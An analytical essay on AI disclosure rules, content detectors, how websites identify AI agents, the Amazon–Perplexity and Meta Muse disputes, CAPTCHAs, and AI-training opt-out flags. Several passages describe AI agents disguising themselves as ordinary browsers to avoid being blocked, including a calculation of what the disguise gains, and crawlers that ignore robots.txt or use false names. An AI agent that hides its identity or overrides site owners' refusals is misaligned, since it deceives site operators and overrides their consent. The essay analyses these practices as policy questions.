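When the detector catches a hidden AI item, viewers discount it by a further factor k for the deception, and the platform imposes a penalty p. Without a disclosure rule, neither applies, and an AI item gets a label only if the detector catches it.

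The charts in the paper use r = 0.3, c = 0.5, k = 0.8 and β = 0.6. With those values, if AI matches human quality (v = 1) and cuts production costs by 40% (δ = 0.6), a penalty of just under 0.05, or 5% of what a human item earns, is enough to stop anyone hiding AI use.

| | No disclosure rule | Disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|
| Creators who use AI | 48% | 29% |
| Items that are AI but have no label | 19% | 0% |
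| Platform's income per item | 0.280 | 0.288 |
| Creators' profit per item | 0.248 | 0.229 |

The platform gains from the rule because it shares in creators' revenue but not their costs. Without the rule, some creators whose audiences dislike AI use it anyway to save money, which reduces the revenue the platform shares. The rule pushes them back to human work, so they lose the savings. Wu and colleagues show that creators as a group never gain from the rule.

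The platform benefits from the rule only when AI quality is in a middle range. In this example, nobody would use AI if its quality were below 0.71, so the rule would change nothing. Above 1.29, the platform loses more from the labels than it gains. If AI work is 20% better than human work, the platform benefits only when AI cuts costs by between roughly 28% and 91%. With smaller savings, the creators who use AI are mostly those whose viewers don't mind it, and the rule deters some of them. With larger savings at this quality, the platform earns more by letting everyone use AI freely. As AI improves, a platform with the rule first lowers the penalty and eventually drops it.

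### How the assumptions hold up

Wu and colleagues write that leading detectors are often less than 80% accurate, citing three papers from 2023, and their charts assume 60%. For text, 60% is now far too low. Over much of the range where the rule benefits the platform, its gain is proportional to (1 − β)/β, where β is the detector's accuracy. Raising accuracy from 60% to 97% cuts the gain in the example from 0.008 to 0.0004, and the creators' loss shrinks in the same proportion. If the detector will almost certainly expose AI use anyway, requiring creators to declare it changes little. An accuracy of 60% may be closer to the truth for video or heavily disguised text, so the model's results are more relevant there.

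In the model, false accusations are also harmless because every wrongly flagged creator wins a free appeal. A detector that is right 60% of the time for both human and AI work would wrongly flag 40% of human items, leading to 320,000 appeals on a platform with 800,000 human items. At the 0.01% false-positive rate that Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini 4 Carbon, there would be 80 appeals.

The model also assumes detection is free, so it leaves out one of the best reasons to ask for declarations, which is that they let a platform save money by checking fewer items. A platform that relied mostly on declarations could run a 97% accurate detector on only one in ten undeclared items. Someone who hid AI use would then have a 9.7% chance of being caught, and in the example, the penalty would have to be about 2.5 times the revenue of a human item to deter everyone. A penalty that heavy would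 make each false alarm more serious.

The assumed size of the viewers' discount is also doubtful. The model spreads f evenly between 0 and 1, so a label halves the value of AI work on average. The experiments support a discount but not this range. If a label never took away more than a fifth of the value, every creator in the example would use AI, and under the rule all would declare it even without a penalty. The platform would then earn about 4% more without the rule.

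The largest omission from the accounts is the harm to viewers who are misled. In the example, the rule costs creators 0.019 per item and earns the platform 0.008, a combined loss of 0.011. It also removes the unlabelled AI items, which were 19% of the total. The rule is therefore worth having overall if each of those items would have harmed viewers by at least 6% of what a human item earns. A fake flood warning could easily do that much harm, but an AI picture of a cat probably wouldn't.

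### Who should run the detectors

A platform can check a post once for all its viewers, which takes less effort than each viewer checking it. But the platform may not want to. In the model, once AI work is good enough, a more accurate detector lowers the platform's profit, because it labels more of the AI work that viewers enjoy, and the label puts them off. This supports making detection a legal duty. *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a duty once reliable tools exist.

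The proposal divides the work by type of organization. Schools and businesses need no new duty, because they will adopt reliable detectors to protect the value of their degrees and their reputations. Newspapers and broadcasters should check everything they publish and flag what AI made, even if an editor has reviewed it. Social media companies have less reputation at stake, so the law should require them to check every post. They would label AI posts, show fewer posts from people who produce AI content in bulk for advertising money, and report how much AI content they host. Search companies would hide sites that publish a lot of AI content without saying so, and regulators would monitor whether competition is enough to make them do this. When the detection tools are not working, users should see a notice so they do not take a missing flag as proof of human work.

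Checking every post for unmarked AI content may cost more than it is worth. By Cao's rule, checking is worthwhile only if the ability to tell two kinds of work apart, multiplied by what is at stake, exceeds the cost of the check. Desai and colleagues put the cost at $27 per 1,000 documents with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram, for documents averaging 751 words. In the earlier comparison, AI made a fifth of the items and each unidentified one did $0.05 of harm, an average of one cent per item checked. Even a perfect detector would cost more than the harm it prevented if each check cost 2.7 cents. Short posts may be cheaper to check, but it would be more sensible to require checks for posts that reach large audiences or concern elections, disasters or money.

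In some other settings, the stakes justify more checking. Cao points to American courts, where sanctions for invented citations have given lawyers a strong reason to check AI-written briefs. Open-source projects have no such protection. AI wrote about a fifth of the vulnerability reports that cURL received in 2025. Only about 5% of all reports were valid, and the maintainers had to read them to find out which ones. A detector would not solve that problem, because both AI-written and human-written reports can be valid or invalid.

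The AI provider could do some of this detection more accurately than anyone else. Knott and colleagues describe a system in which the provider keeps a private log of everything its model writes and searches it for matches, as a plagiarism checker does. Such a search can survive paraphrasing better than a watermark. The provider can also see the prompts, so it could avoid flagging text that the user wrote and only asked the model to "tidy up". This would protect students whom detectors now flag for using AI to polish their own work, but the provider would have to store a large amount of private writing. Knott and colleagues suggest that governments pay some of the cost of compliance, especially for smaller companies.

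A university can best use a detector's flag as a reason to ask questions. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at the student's drafts, revision histories and any AI use she has disclosed, and having her explain the work. This takes the teacher's time and some of the student's, but it places little burden on her if the ideas are hers. It also tests her understanding, which a detector cannot do.

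The choice of detector also affects privacy. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the reviewer in 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, using only the text. It also identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. A journal that uses a general-purpose model to check whether AI wrote a review therefore gives the text to a system that may be able to identify the reviewer. A specialised detector that returns only a score would avoid that risk, but it costs about 14 times as much at the prices above.

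## Identifying AI agents, or making people prove they are human

Some website visitors are now AI agents, reading or buying for someone else, and a site has well under a second to decide what to send each visitor. The site can rely on what an agent declares about itself, infer from technical traces and behaviour that no person is clicking, or ask every visitor to prove that they are human. Declaration puts most of the work on the agent's maker, inference puts it on the site, and proof of humanity puts it on people who are not using an agent.

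### Names, addresses and signatures

The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is by a name in its User-Agent string, such as ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's software sends when it fetches a page for someone using ChatGPT. A site can check the name against the network addresses that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others publish, but this works only for companies that run their agents from addresses they control. An agent on a shopper's laptop uses the shopper's address, which doesn't show who made the agent.

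Web Bot Auth identifies an agent by a signature instead of an address. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, describes the steps. The agent's maker keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed place on its website. The agent adds three lines to every request: the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and a pointer to the maker's keys. The site receiving the request, or a security company working for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. Cloudflare, which handles traffic between many websites and their visitors, proposed the method in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a working-group draft on September 1, 2026.

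A valid signature shows that the request came from whoever controls the private key, but not who the agent is working for or whether it will behave. Chan and colleagues propose agent IDs that could carry such information. Each ID would describe one instance of an agent, meaning the model as set up for a particular user, with its own memory and tools. Two instances of the same model may deserve different treatment, because one user may have authorised purchases and another only price comparisons. The ID could hold certificates that someone else can check and revoke. These would state what data the agent collects, which tools it can use and how far it may act alone. The ID could also link to a person or company without making that link public, and might reveal only that some real person is responsible.

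Agent IDs would be useful only if websites recognised them, so the first agent makers to adopt them would gain little. Stores also have part of the information already, because a shopper who sends an agent to buy something usually has to log in. The store can trace the purchase to her account, but it cannot tell whether she or her agent is clicking.

### Traces and behaviour

If a visitor doesn't declare what it is, a site has to identify it from fingerprints. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it offers a list of encryption methods, whose contents and order vary by program. A simple script that identifies itself as Chrome often sends a list that doesn't match Chrome's. The site can also send a small program for the visitor's browser to run and check the result, since many crawlers don't run such programs. Later it can look at behaviour, such as how quickly the visitor moves from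 page to page.

Chen and colleagues wrote software that copied Chrome's name and connection fingerprint but did not run the programs that web pages contain. About 10% of the sites that served a full browser refused this software. The rest either did not detect the difference or allowed it. An agent like Comet is even harder to detect because it works inside a full browser, on the shopper's own machine and from her own internet address. Most of the technical traces then match a human visit, since only the clicking is automated.

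### What an honest name costs

Chen and colleagues also tested how sites treat agents that give a name. Advertisements and headlines change between visits, so a simple comparison of text flagged 7.2% of sites even when both visits used the same name. Their measurement system, PARALLAX, therefore requested each page 18 times, usually within a minute or two. Three requests used Chrome's name and fifteen used other identities, in random order. Apart from one that asked for a different page format, the requests differed only in the name. A refusal counted only if all three Chrome requests had succeeded.

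The researchers started from a list of the 10,000 most popular domains in October 2026. Many don't serve ordinary web pages, and others belong to the same site as another domain on the list, so 4,705 sites were left to compare.

| Name given | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Chrome, as a check on the method | 0.2% |
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User, Anthropic's page fetcher | 17.7% |
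| ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's page fetcher | 21.2% |
| Googlebot, Google's search crawler | 21.6% |
| GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler | 26.2% |

These requests came from a university network. In a smaller sample of homepages, 16% of sites refused ChatGPT-User from a home connection and 12% from a data centre in Australia. Fewer of the less popular sites refused the AI page fetchers (8% to 11%). In 88% of refusals, the site's robots.txt did not exclude the fetcher, so checking that file beforehand would not have predicted the refusal.

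Sites refused Googlebot about as often as ChatGPT-User, so dislike of AI cannot be the main reason. Cloudflare and Akamai handle traffic for 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Among sites using Akamai, 45% refused ChatGPT-User and 32% refused the unknown bot, which suggests a general suspicion of bots. Among sites using Cloudflare, 27% refused ChatGPT-User but only 0.9% refused the unknown bot, which suggests that particular bots are blocked by name.

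The researchers could not send requests from an AI company's own addresses, so they used Anthropic's product to have its real fetcher try to retrieve 326 pages. Of these, 180 had refused their copy of Claude-User. The real fetcher retrieved 77% of the 180. It did not fetch another 14% because of robots.txt or an opt-out, and sites blocked only 2%. The real fetcher's software also differed from the copy's, so its address may not explain the whole improvement, and other companies' fetchers may do better or worse.

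Chen and colleagues conclude that agents that declare themselves lose little access to sites if their company has its own address ranges, and much more if it doesn't. Their figures support a milder conclusion. A request from a university that calls itself ChatGPT-User is an impersonation, and a site has good reason to turn it away. A small developer would presumably use its own agent's name, so the closest test is the unknown research bot, which lost access to about one site in 18. That is far fewer than the copies of famous agents lost, but about eleven times as many as Firefox. The developer would probably lose more sites as its agent became better known, because well-known names are more likely to end up on blocking lists. It would then need a way to prove that the name is its own.

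The temptation to use a browser's name is easy to calculate. In a sample of 1,028 sites, 19.3% of those that served a full browser as Chrome refused it as ChatGPT-User. If a visit is worth v to the agent's maker, the disguise is worth 0.193v more per visit on average. Suppose sites catch a disguised agent with probability q and can impose a penalty F. Honesty then pays if

qF ≥ 0.193v

If sites catch one disguised visit in ten, the penalty F has to equal the value of about two visits to deter disguise, which is not heavy. At a store that refuses every declared agent, however, an agent gains v by disguising itself and nothing by being honest, so F has to equal the value of ten visits. Verification would reduce the first figure, because it gets honest agents into more sites. It would not reduce the second, because that store refuses agents even when it knows exactly whose they are.

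Turning an agent away also hurts its user, who sees the agent's answer but not the block page. Chen and colleagues had six AI models answer questions from the pages that agents received. When the models had only a block page, their answers differed materially from answers based on the real page in nearly every case, even after allowing for ordinary page changes.

A site could also use an agent's declared name to show it different content from what people see. Chen and colleagues found only four sites that gave AI systems text that ordinary browsers did not receive. One was a major news publisher that included a bank's sponsored copy in its pages for AI visitors. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI companies also fetch pages as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's version. To do this, the companies would have to make some visits without declaring an agent.

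### Amazon, Perplexity and Muse

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over the Comet browser tested whether a store can use the law to make AI agents identify themselves. A 2016 Ninth Circuit ruling seemed to favour Amazon. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords with it, and that a company that keeps accessing the platform after a cease-and-desist letter is breaking the federal anti-hacking statute.

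Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon an injunction against Perplexity on March 9, 2026, though she called the question close. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's store and required it to destroy data it had obtained there. The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it just before its start date, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and vacated it on August 4.

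McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains the court's reasoning. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access without authority, and that word covers people and companies. Comet's assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the shopper using it is the one who accesses the store. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability, and they resolved the statute's ambiguity in the defendant's favour, as courts do with criminal laws. Rijo (2026), in *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim*, adds that the judges rejected Amazon's evidence of harm. An assistant that misses the best price may give a worse shopping experience, but that did not show Amazon had lost its customers' goodwill.

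Amazon can still enforce its terms of service by threatening the account of a shopper who agreed to them, but she has no say in how Comet identifies itself. Perplexity could change that for every shopper at once. Under the least-cost-avoider rule, penalizing shoppers therefore targets the wrong party, unless it leads them to switch to agents that identify themselves.

After the Ninth Circuit refused in September to reconsider its injunction ruling, Amazon turned to contract law. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint that also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The injunction ruling did not settle the rest of the case, and the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, including tort law.

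By then, Amazon was also dealing with Muse, an assistant Meta had launched on September 8 that shops for its user. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on September 20. Shoppers saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was breaking terms they had agreed to. Amazon told Bishop (2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*) that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use stored passwords without seeing them.

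Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, argues that Amazon relied on its terms because Muse had no name that Amazon could list in robots.txt and the hacking statute was no longer available. But the statute may still be available against Muse. The Ninth Circuit stressed that Comet's requests come from the shopper's own computer, whereas Muse has its own browser on a virtual machine in the cloud, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*. A court could decide that Meta is accessing the store, because its service sends the requests, or that the user is, because she gives the order.

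OpenAI had been more open about its agent's identity, but gained nothing from it at Amazon. In November 2025, Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported that Amazon had added a rule against ChatGPT-User by name. Because the agent gave its name, Amazon could exclude it with one line of text instead of the public confrontation it needed to exclude an agent that didn't.

Even so, Meta began signing some of Muse's requests with Web Bot Auth around October 12, without announcing it. Jérôme Segura of the bot-detection company DataDome noticed the signatures and described them in a post that Rijo reported. Segura thought Meta was testing the method, and said that signed requests were increasing but still relatively few. He concluded that sites still needed fingerprinting to catch the rest. DataDome sells fingerprinting, but his conclusion is hard to dispute when so few requests are signed.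 Signing may still be in Meta's interest, since sites that welcome Muse could then admit it without also admitting impostors.

### What it costs people to prove they are human

The traditional proof of humanity is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 of them. People took about 9 to 15 seconds to read distorted text and got 50% to 84% right. Other researchers' published programs could read such text in under a second, with almost no mistakes. Picture puzzles stayed hard for software only a little longer. By 2024, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer had a program that solved every picture challenge it encountered in one of Google's most widely used CAPTCHAs. Today's agents are far more capable, so a visible puzzle now mostly delays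 people.

*Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) estimated that people had spent 819 million hours over 13 years on that Google system alone, worth about $6.1 billion in wages. This values an hour at about $7.50, close to the American federal minimum wage, and many people would value their time more highly. Sites don't pay for this time, although they lose the customers who give up.

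CAPTCHAs are harder for blind people, because the usual alternative to a picture is a recording of distorted speech. In a 2010 experiment by Bursztein and colleagues, audio puzzles took people 28 seconds on average and visual ones took 10. When three people tried the same audio puzzle, all three gave the same answer only 31% of the time, compared with 71% for visual puzzles. The designs have changed since, but in a survey by the accessibility organisation WebAIM published in 2024, screen-reader users still ranked CAPTCHAs as the most troublesome feature of the web.

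Newer methods are meant to work without the user noticing. Rijo reported that in September 2026 Chrome began testing a cryptographic way to show that a browser session belongs to a person. One established design for such proofs is the anonymous token. The browser creates a random number and disguises it mathematically. An issuer that has some reason to trust the device, such as its manufacturer, signs the disguised number. The browser then removes the disguise and shows the signed number to a website. The site can check the signature, but the issuer can't match the number to the disguised one it signed, so it can't track the person across websites.

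Anonymous tokens save time but give the issuer power over who counts as a person. In 2023, Google proposed letting browsers certify the device they run on. Critics, including the browser maker Mozilla, objected that sites might turn away people with unusual browsers or modified devices. Google dropped the proposal that year. Any similar system needs another way to admit people whose devices cannot supply a token, often a CAPTCHA.

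*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, describes a credential that people could use to prove online that they are human. An issuer, perhaps a government, checks that someone is a real person and has not already received a credential from it. The holder can then prove this to any website without giving her name. Each site sees a different pseudonym, so sites cannot combine their records, and the issuer cannot see where she uses the credential. Limiting each person to one credential matters where someone could gain by pretending to be many people, as in an online vote. A CAPTCHA can't enforce that limit, because one person can solve many puzzles.

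Most of the privacy risk comes at enrolment. The issuer may need a passport, an in-person visit or a scan of the face or eyes, and thieves could steal the data it keeps. People without documents may be unable to enrol. If many sites came to require credentials, losing one could shut a person out of much of the web, and a country's only issuer could decide who took part. Competing issuers would reduce this power, but they would also let one person collect several credentials.

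A store can't tell from any of these proofs whether a person or an agent is clicking. A shopper can solve a puzzle, or let her browser supply a token, and then hand over to Comet. She could also lend an agent her personhood credential. Chan and colleagues, citing Adler and colleagues, suggest that an agent might show only that a real person is responsible for it. That would be enough for some purposes, and the credential would then identify the agent as someone's agent rather than pass it off as a person.

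### Comparing the total costs

All the figures in this example are hypothetical. A store receives 1,000,000 visits, 950,000 from people and 50,000 from agents. Each unrecognised agent costs the store $0.10, and recognised agents do no harm. A puzzle takes a person ten seconds, worth $0.05 if their time is valued at $18 an hour, and 1% of people give up, which costs the store $1 each time. No agent can solve the puzzle, which is a generous assumption. Detection software costs $0.001 a visit, misses 20% of agents and flags 1% of people, who then have to solve the puzzle. 60% of agents sign their requests, at a cost too small to count.

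| Arrangement | Puzzles and lost visits | Detection software | Unrecognised agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | $0 | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Every visitor solves a puzzle | $57,000 | $0 | $0 | $57,000 |
| Detection, with a puzzle for flagged visitors | $570 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,570 |
| Signed requests alone | $0 | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Signed requests, then detection for the rest | $570 | $970 | $400 | $1,940 |

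Testing everyone costs more than ten times as much as doing nothing, even with a perfect puzzle. It would be better than the last arrangement only if each unrecognised agent did about $14 of harm. That might be true in a sale of scarce concert tickets, where resellers' bots can take the seats, but it is unlikely when people are browsing for shoes. If 95% of people had a device that supplied an anonymous token for free and the rest solved puzzles, puzzles and lost visits would cost $2,850 instead of $57,000, all of it from the 5% without such a device.

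If the store refused all flagged visitors, it would lose 9,500 human visits worth $9,500, and detection would cost more than having no signal. Showing them a puzzle instead gives people flagged by mistake a way to prove they are human.

Signing adds little when detection works well, but it becomes more valuable as agents look more like ordinary browsers. If the software missed 80% of agents instead of 20%, detection alone would cost $5,570, more than using no signal. Using both detection and signed requests would cost $3,140, while signed requests alone would still cost $2,000. A store facing agents like Comet would then do best to rely on signatures and stop paying for detection.

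These totals assume that the store lets in the agents it recognises. If it used the signatures to block all 30,000 signed agents, and each refusal cost a shopper $0.10 in convenience, the loss would be $3,000, and signing would be no better than having no signal. Makers would also stop signing. Identification is joint care because the maker's signature is useful only if the site checks it and doesn't treat it as a reason to refuse the agent. The maker is the least-cost avoider for signing, and the site is the least-cost avoider for handling the signature properly.

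### Objections to compulsory IDs

A law could require every agent to identify itself. Requiring all providers to watermark removed much of their fear of losing customers to rivals that didn't. A similar rule would help agent providers less, because their losses come from websites blocking their agents. If every shopping agent had to identify itself, a store could block them all.

Competition is therefore a serious objection, because a store like Amazon has commercial as well as protective reasons to keep agents out. MediaPost reported that the Ninth Circuit, in lifting the injunction, wrote that keeping Perplexity out would "impair consumer choice". In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman says that sites need to be able to keep out hostile visitors, but will claim more of that power than they need. If contracts could bar any kind of software, people might have to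 check whether they are allowed to visit each site.

One reply is to require agents to identify themselves but limit a store's right to refuse them. A store could demand a signature but refuse agents only for their conduct, such as how many pages they request or how they handle passwords, under published rules that also apply to its own agent. A regulator would have to enforce those rules, and a store could write them in its own favor. But without some limit on refusal, compulsory identification mainly helps companies that already control the customer relationship.

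A second competition worry concerns the companies that check the IDs. Chen and colleagues favour signed requests partly because any developer can create a key, whereas few own a range of addresses. Signing would make it easier to prove an agent's name but wouldn't make anyone trust it. Cloudflare has published a format for registries, which are curated lists where sites can look up agents' keys. Sites may turn away a new developer's agent, even with a valid signature, because it isn't on the list. Since Cloudflare and Akamai already account for three-quarters of the refusals PARALLAX found, their rules for listing an agent could matter as much as the law. An open application process with a right of appeal would cost them something but save each small developer from having to persuade thousands of sites separately.

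Defenders of IDs can point out that Web Bot Auth protects users' privacy by naming the company that runs an agent, not its user. A store can learn from Muse's signature that Meta sent a request, but not which Meta customer asked for it. This protection depends on the company having many customers. Someone who runs an open-source agent at home is both operator and user, so sites could track her personally if her signature stayed the same from site to site. The law could exempt personal agents below some level of traffic, or accept anonymous proof that a real person is responsible. Dishonest operators could claim the exemption falsely, but they would be unlikely to sign honestly anyway.

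Researchers need an exemption too. PARALLAX could show how sites treat agents only because it also visited the same pages under a browser's name. A strict rule against undeclared software would have made the study illegal. It would also stop an AI company from checking that its agent gets the same page as a person.

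## Consent flags for AI training and data use

A website owner who can recognise an AI crawler still has to state what she allows it to do. The oldest method is to forbid crawlers by name, which fails when a crawler uses a new or false name. Newer flags specify the use, such as training, instead of the crawler. They save owners work but don't settle what a developer may do when an owner has expressed no preference.

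### From naming crawlers to naming uses

Robots.txt dates from 1994 and became an official internet standard in 2022. The file sits at a fixed address on each website and contains groups of lines such as these:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first line identifies OpenAI's training crawler, and the second is a request for it to stay away from every page, since the slash matches the start of every page's path. The next group allows the crawler that collects pages for ChatGPT's search. The last group applies to every other crawler and disallows only the drafts folder. If two rules in a group match the same page, the longer one applies.

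*robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), a Japanese guide from AI観測ラボ, uses the first two groups to show that "Allow" and "Disallow" control whether a crawler may fetch a page, not what its operator does with the page later. The owner can refuse training and accept search here only because OpenAI runs a separate crawler for each. If a company uses one crawler for both purposes, she has to accept or refuse them together.

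The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set up a working group, AI Preferences (AIPREF), to write flags for different uses of content. IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) proposes the line `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`, which an owner can put in robots.txt or send with a single page. Another draft, Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026), defines training as using a work to change the learned parameters of a model that generates content. It defines search as directing people to the original with a link, which excludes AI summaries.

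In that August draft, a chatbot that fetched a news article to answer a question fell into neither category. The next version had three categories (日高, 2026, *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案*). The group has nearly settled the first two definitions but is still arguing about how to define AI uses other than training, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026).

The August draft also treats an owner who writes `train-ai=no` instead of `train-ai=n`, or uses a capital letter in the label, as having expressed no preference. Ayres warns that lawmakers who set the conditions for escaping a default should consider the harm from people's mistakes. A developer's software could easily recognise "no", so changing the software's rules would prevent this mistake more cheaply than training millions of owners.

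### Four companies and one token

The working group has moved slowly. An earlier attempt to approve its drafts ended without consensus, and IETF meeting notes describe narrowing the drafts to a smaller set of terms. On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a quicker alternative. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that a site owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group but puts `__usage_ai-training` where the crawler's name would go. The owner can refuse training by every participating company in two lines and add a third to make an exception for, say, a folder of press releases.

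The token removes the need to list crawlers, which OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* gives as the reason for the change. It also requires little work from developers, since their crawlers already read robots.txt. But it comes from *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a personal submission by Kelley, an Anthropic engineer, that has no formal standing at the IETF. Microsoft will honour the token from February 1, 2027, and Google plans to start early that year. OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date.

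The companies also differ in how they will interpret the token. Google will use it to keep a site's pages out of both training and Gemini answers that draw on the web, so a publisher can't use it to refuse training while still appearing in those answers. Microsoft will drop its older opt-out on March 1, so site owners who have already opted out will have to do so again in the new format. Microsoft could convert the old opt-outs itself at much lower total cost.

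Cooper points out that the token has no counterpart for search, although two of its backers run nearly the whole web search market. She thinks it may become the usual flag whatever the IETF decides, because these four companies will read it.

### Licences, metadata and registries

An owner may want to set terms instead of refusing. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which a group of mainly American publishers released in December 2025, adds a pointer in robots.txt to a licence file. The licence can set a price or other conditions for any automated use, for all AI uses, or separately for training, AI answers and search. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) compares RSL with several older formats and with Cloudflare's Content Signals, which offers three of these categories without the licence file. Developers have to make their crawlers read each format an owner might choose, so every new format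 adds work and gives careless developers another excuse for ignoring owners' terms.

All these flags belong to a website. If a fan copies a photographer's picture to his blog, the blog's robots.txt applies there, not hers. Metadata inside the picture can travel with it, and both C2PA records and IPTC's photo metadata can include an AI opt-out, but platforms strip the opt-out along with the rest of the metadata. Under Keller and Thomson's draft, the strictest preference takes precedence if several apply. The photographer's refusal would override the blog's permission if it survived in the file and the crawler looked for it.

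Publishing software may not connect licences to training preferences. TheDropTimes' *Drupal AI Training Controls and Content Rights Gaps* (2026) found that Drupal, a program that runs many websites, can store a picture's licence, but turning that licence into a training preference takes a separate step.

A registry lists works in one place, so a developer can check its collection against the list before training. The best-known example, from the start-up Spawning, let artists search for their pictures in a training dataset and ask for their removal. By March 2023 it had collected opt-outs for about 80 million works, mostly from platforms that registered works in bulk. A registry of web addresses misses copies posted at other addresses. A registry that compares the pictures themselves can find those copies, but its operator has to store a fingerprint of each work and check that whoever registers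 the work owns it.

| Flag | Where it sits | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler rule in robots.txt | The website's own file | New or false crawler names, copies on other sites |
| AIPREF line or shared token | The same file, or a page's header for AIPREF | Developers who don't take part, uses without a category |
| RSL licence | A file that robots.txt points to | Crawlers that don't read it, owners who can't afford to enforce it |
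| Metadata | Inside the picture | Platforms strip it |
| Registry | A central list | Works and copies that nobody has entered |
| Global Privacy Control | The user's browser | Covers personal data, not published works |

### Who sets the flags, and which crawlers obey

Most artists want to keep AI crawlers away but can't use robots.txt, the usual tool for this. Liu, Luo and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists for *Somesite I Used to Crawl* (2025). Nearly all wanted something that would deter AI crawlers, but about 60% had never heard of robots.txt. The researchers also looked at more than 1,100 artists' websites and found that over three quarters used hosting services that didn't let customers edit the file. Squarespace, a hosting company, offered a simple switch for blocking AI crawlers, but only 17% of the artists there had turned it on. Some of the others may not have minded crawlers,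 but given the survey, it seems more likely that they didn't know about the switch.

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, audited 14,000 web domains behind common AI training datasets. It found that within a year, robots.txt rules had come to fully restrict about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used dataset, and 28% of the text from C4's most important, actively maintained sources. Websites' terms of service restricted 45% of C4. *Is Misinformation More Open?* found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to about 60% in May 2025, while only 9% of misinformation sites did so. A model trained on the sites that remain open may therefore learn from worse sources, a harm that doesn't affect only site owners or only developers.

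Some types of crawler obey robots.txt more than others. For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues changed the robots.txt files on their university's sites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. Liu and colleagues found that most big companies' training crawlers obeyed the file, but most crawlers fetching pages for AI assistants didn't. ByteDance's Bytespider was the clear exception among the training crawlers.

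TollBit, which sells publishers a way to charge AI companies, reported that 13% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3% two quarters earlier. TollBit benefits when publishers are alarmed, and its customers aren't a random sample of websites. Part of the rise may reflect a dispute about what robots.txt covers. In December 2025 OpenAI changed its documentation to state that robots.txt may not apply when a user asks ChatGPT to fetch a page, reasoning that the user is the visitor. By that reasoning, a publisher's refusal applies to OpenAI's training crawler but not to ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for users.

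All these studies undercount crawlers that hide behind another name, as some did in the canary-token experiment. Website owners get little help from American law. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed part of the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI. The judge reasoned that robots.txt is more like a "keep off the grass" sign than a lock, so ignoring it didn't break the federal law against getting round technical protections.

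### Who has to speak first

EU law requires copyright owners to state their objection if they don't want their works mined. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has expressly reserved that use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for works online. The opposite rule would require the developer to get permission first. Alternatively, the developer could infer the owner's wishes from whatever she has written and where she has published it.

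The opt-out is a kind of penalty default, since owners who dislike it have to reveal their wishes to escape it. But a penalty default works only on people who know it exists and how to escape it, and most of the artists in Liu and colleagues' survey didn't. Artists know their own wishes better than any developer does, but a developer knows better what a crawler is, what it will read and how the developer plans to use the material.

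Requiring permission puts the burden on developers, who must disclose who they are and what they plan to do before they can get any data. Asking for permission is expensive when there are many works and each is worth little. LAION-5B, a dataset built by the German non-profit LAION, contains 5.85 billion pairs of pictures and descriptions, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). At one cent per picture, asking for permission would have cost $58.5 million. A large developer can instead sign contracts with the biggest publishers and picture agencies, but a small developer can't afford many of those, and small creators may never get an offer.

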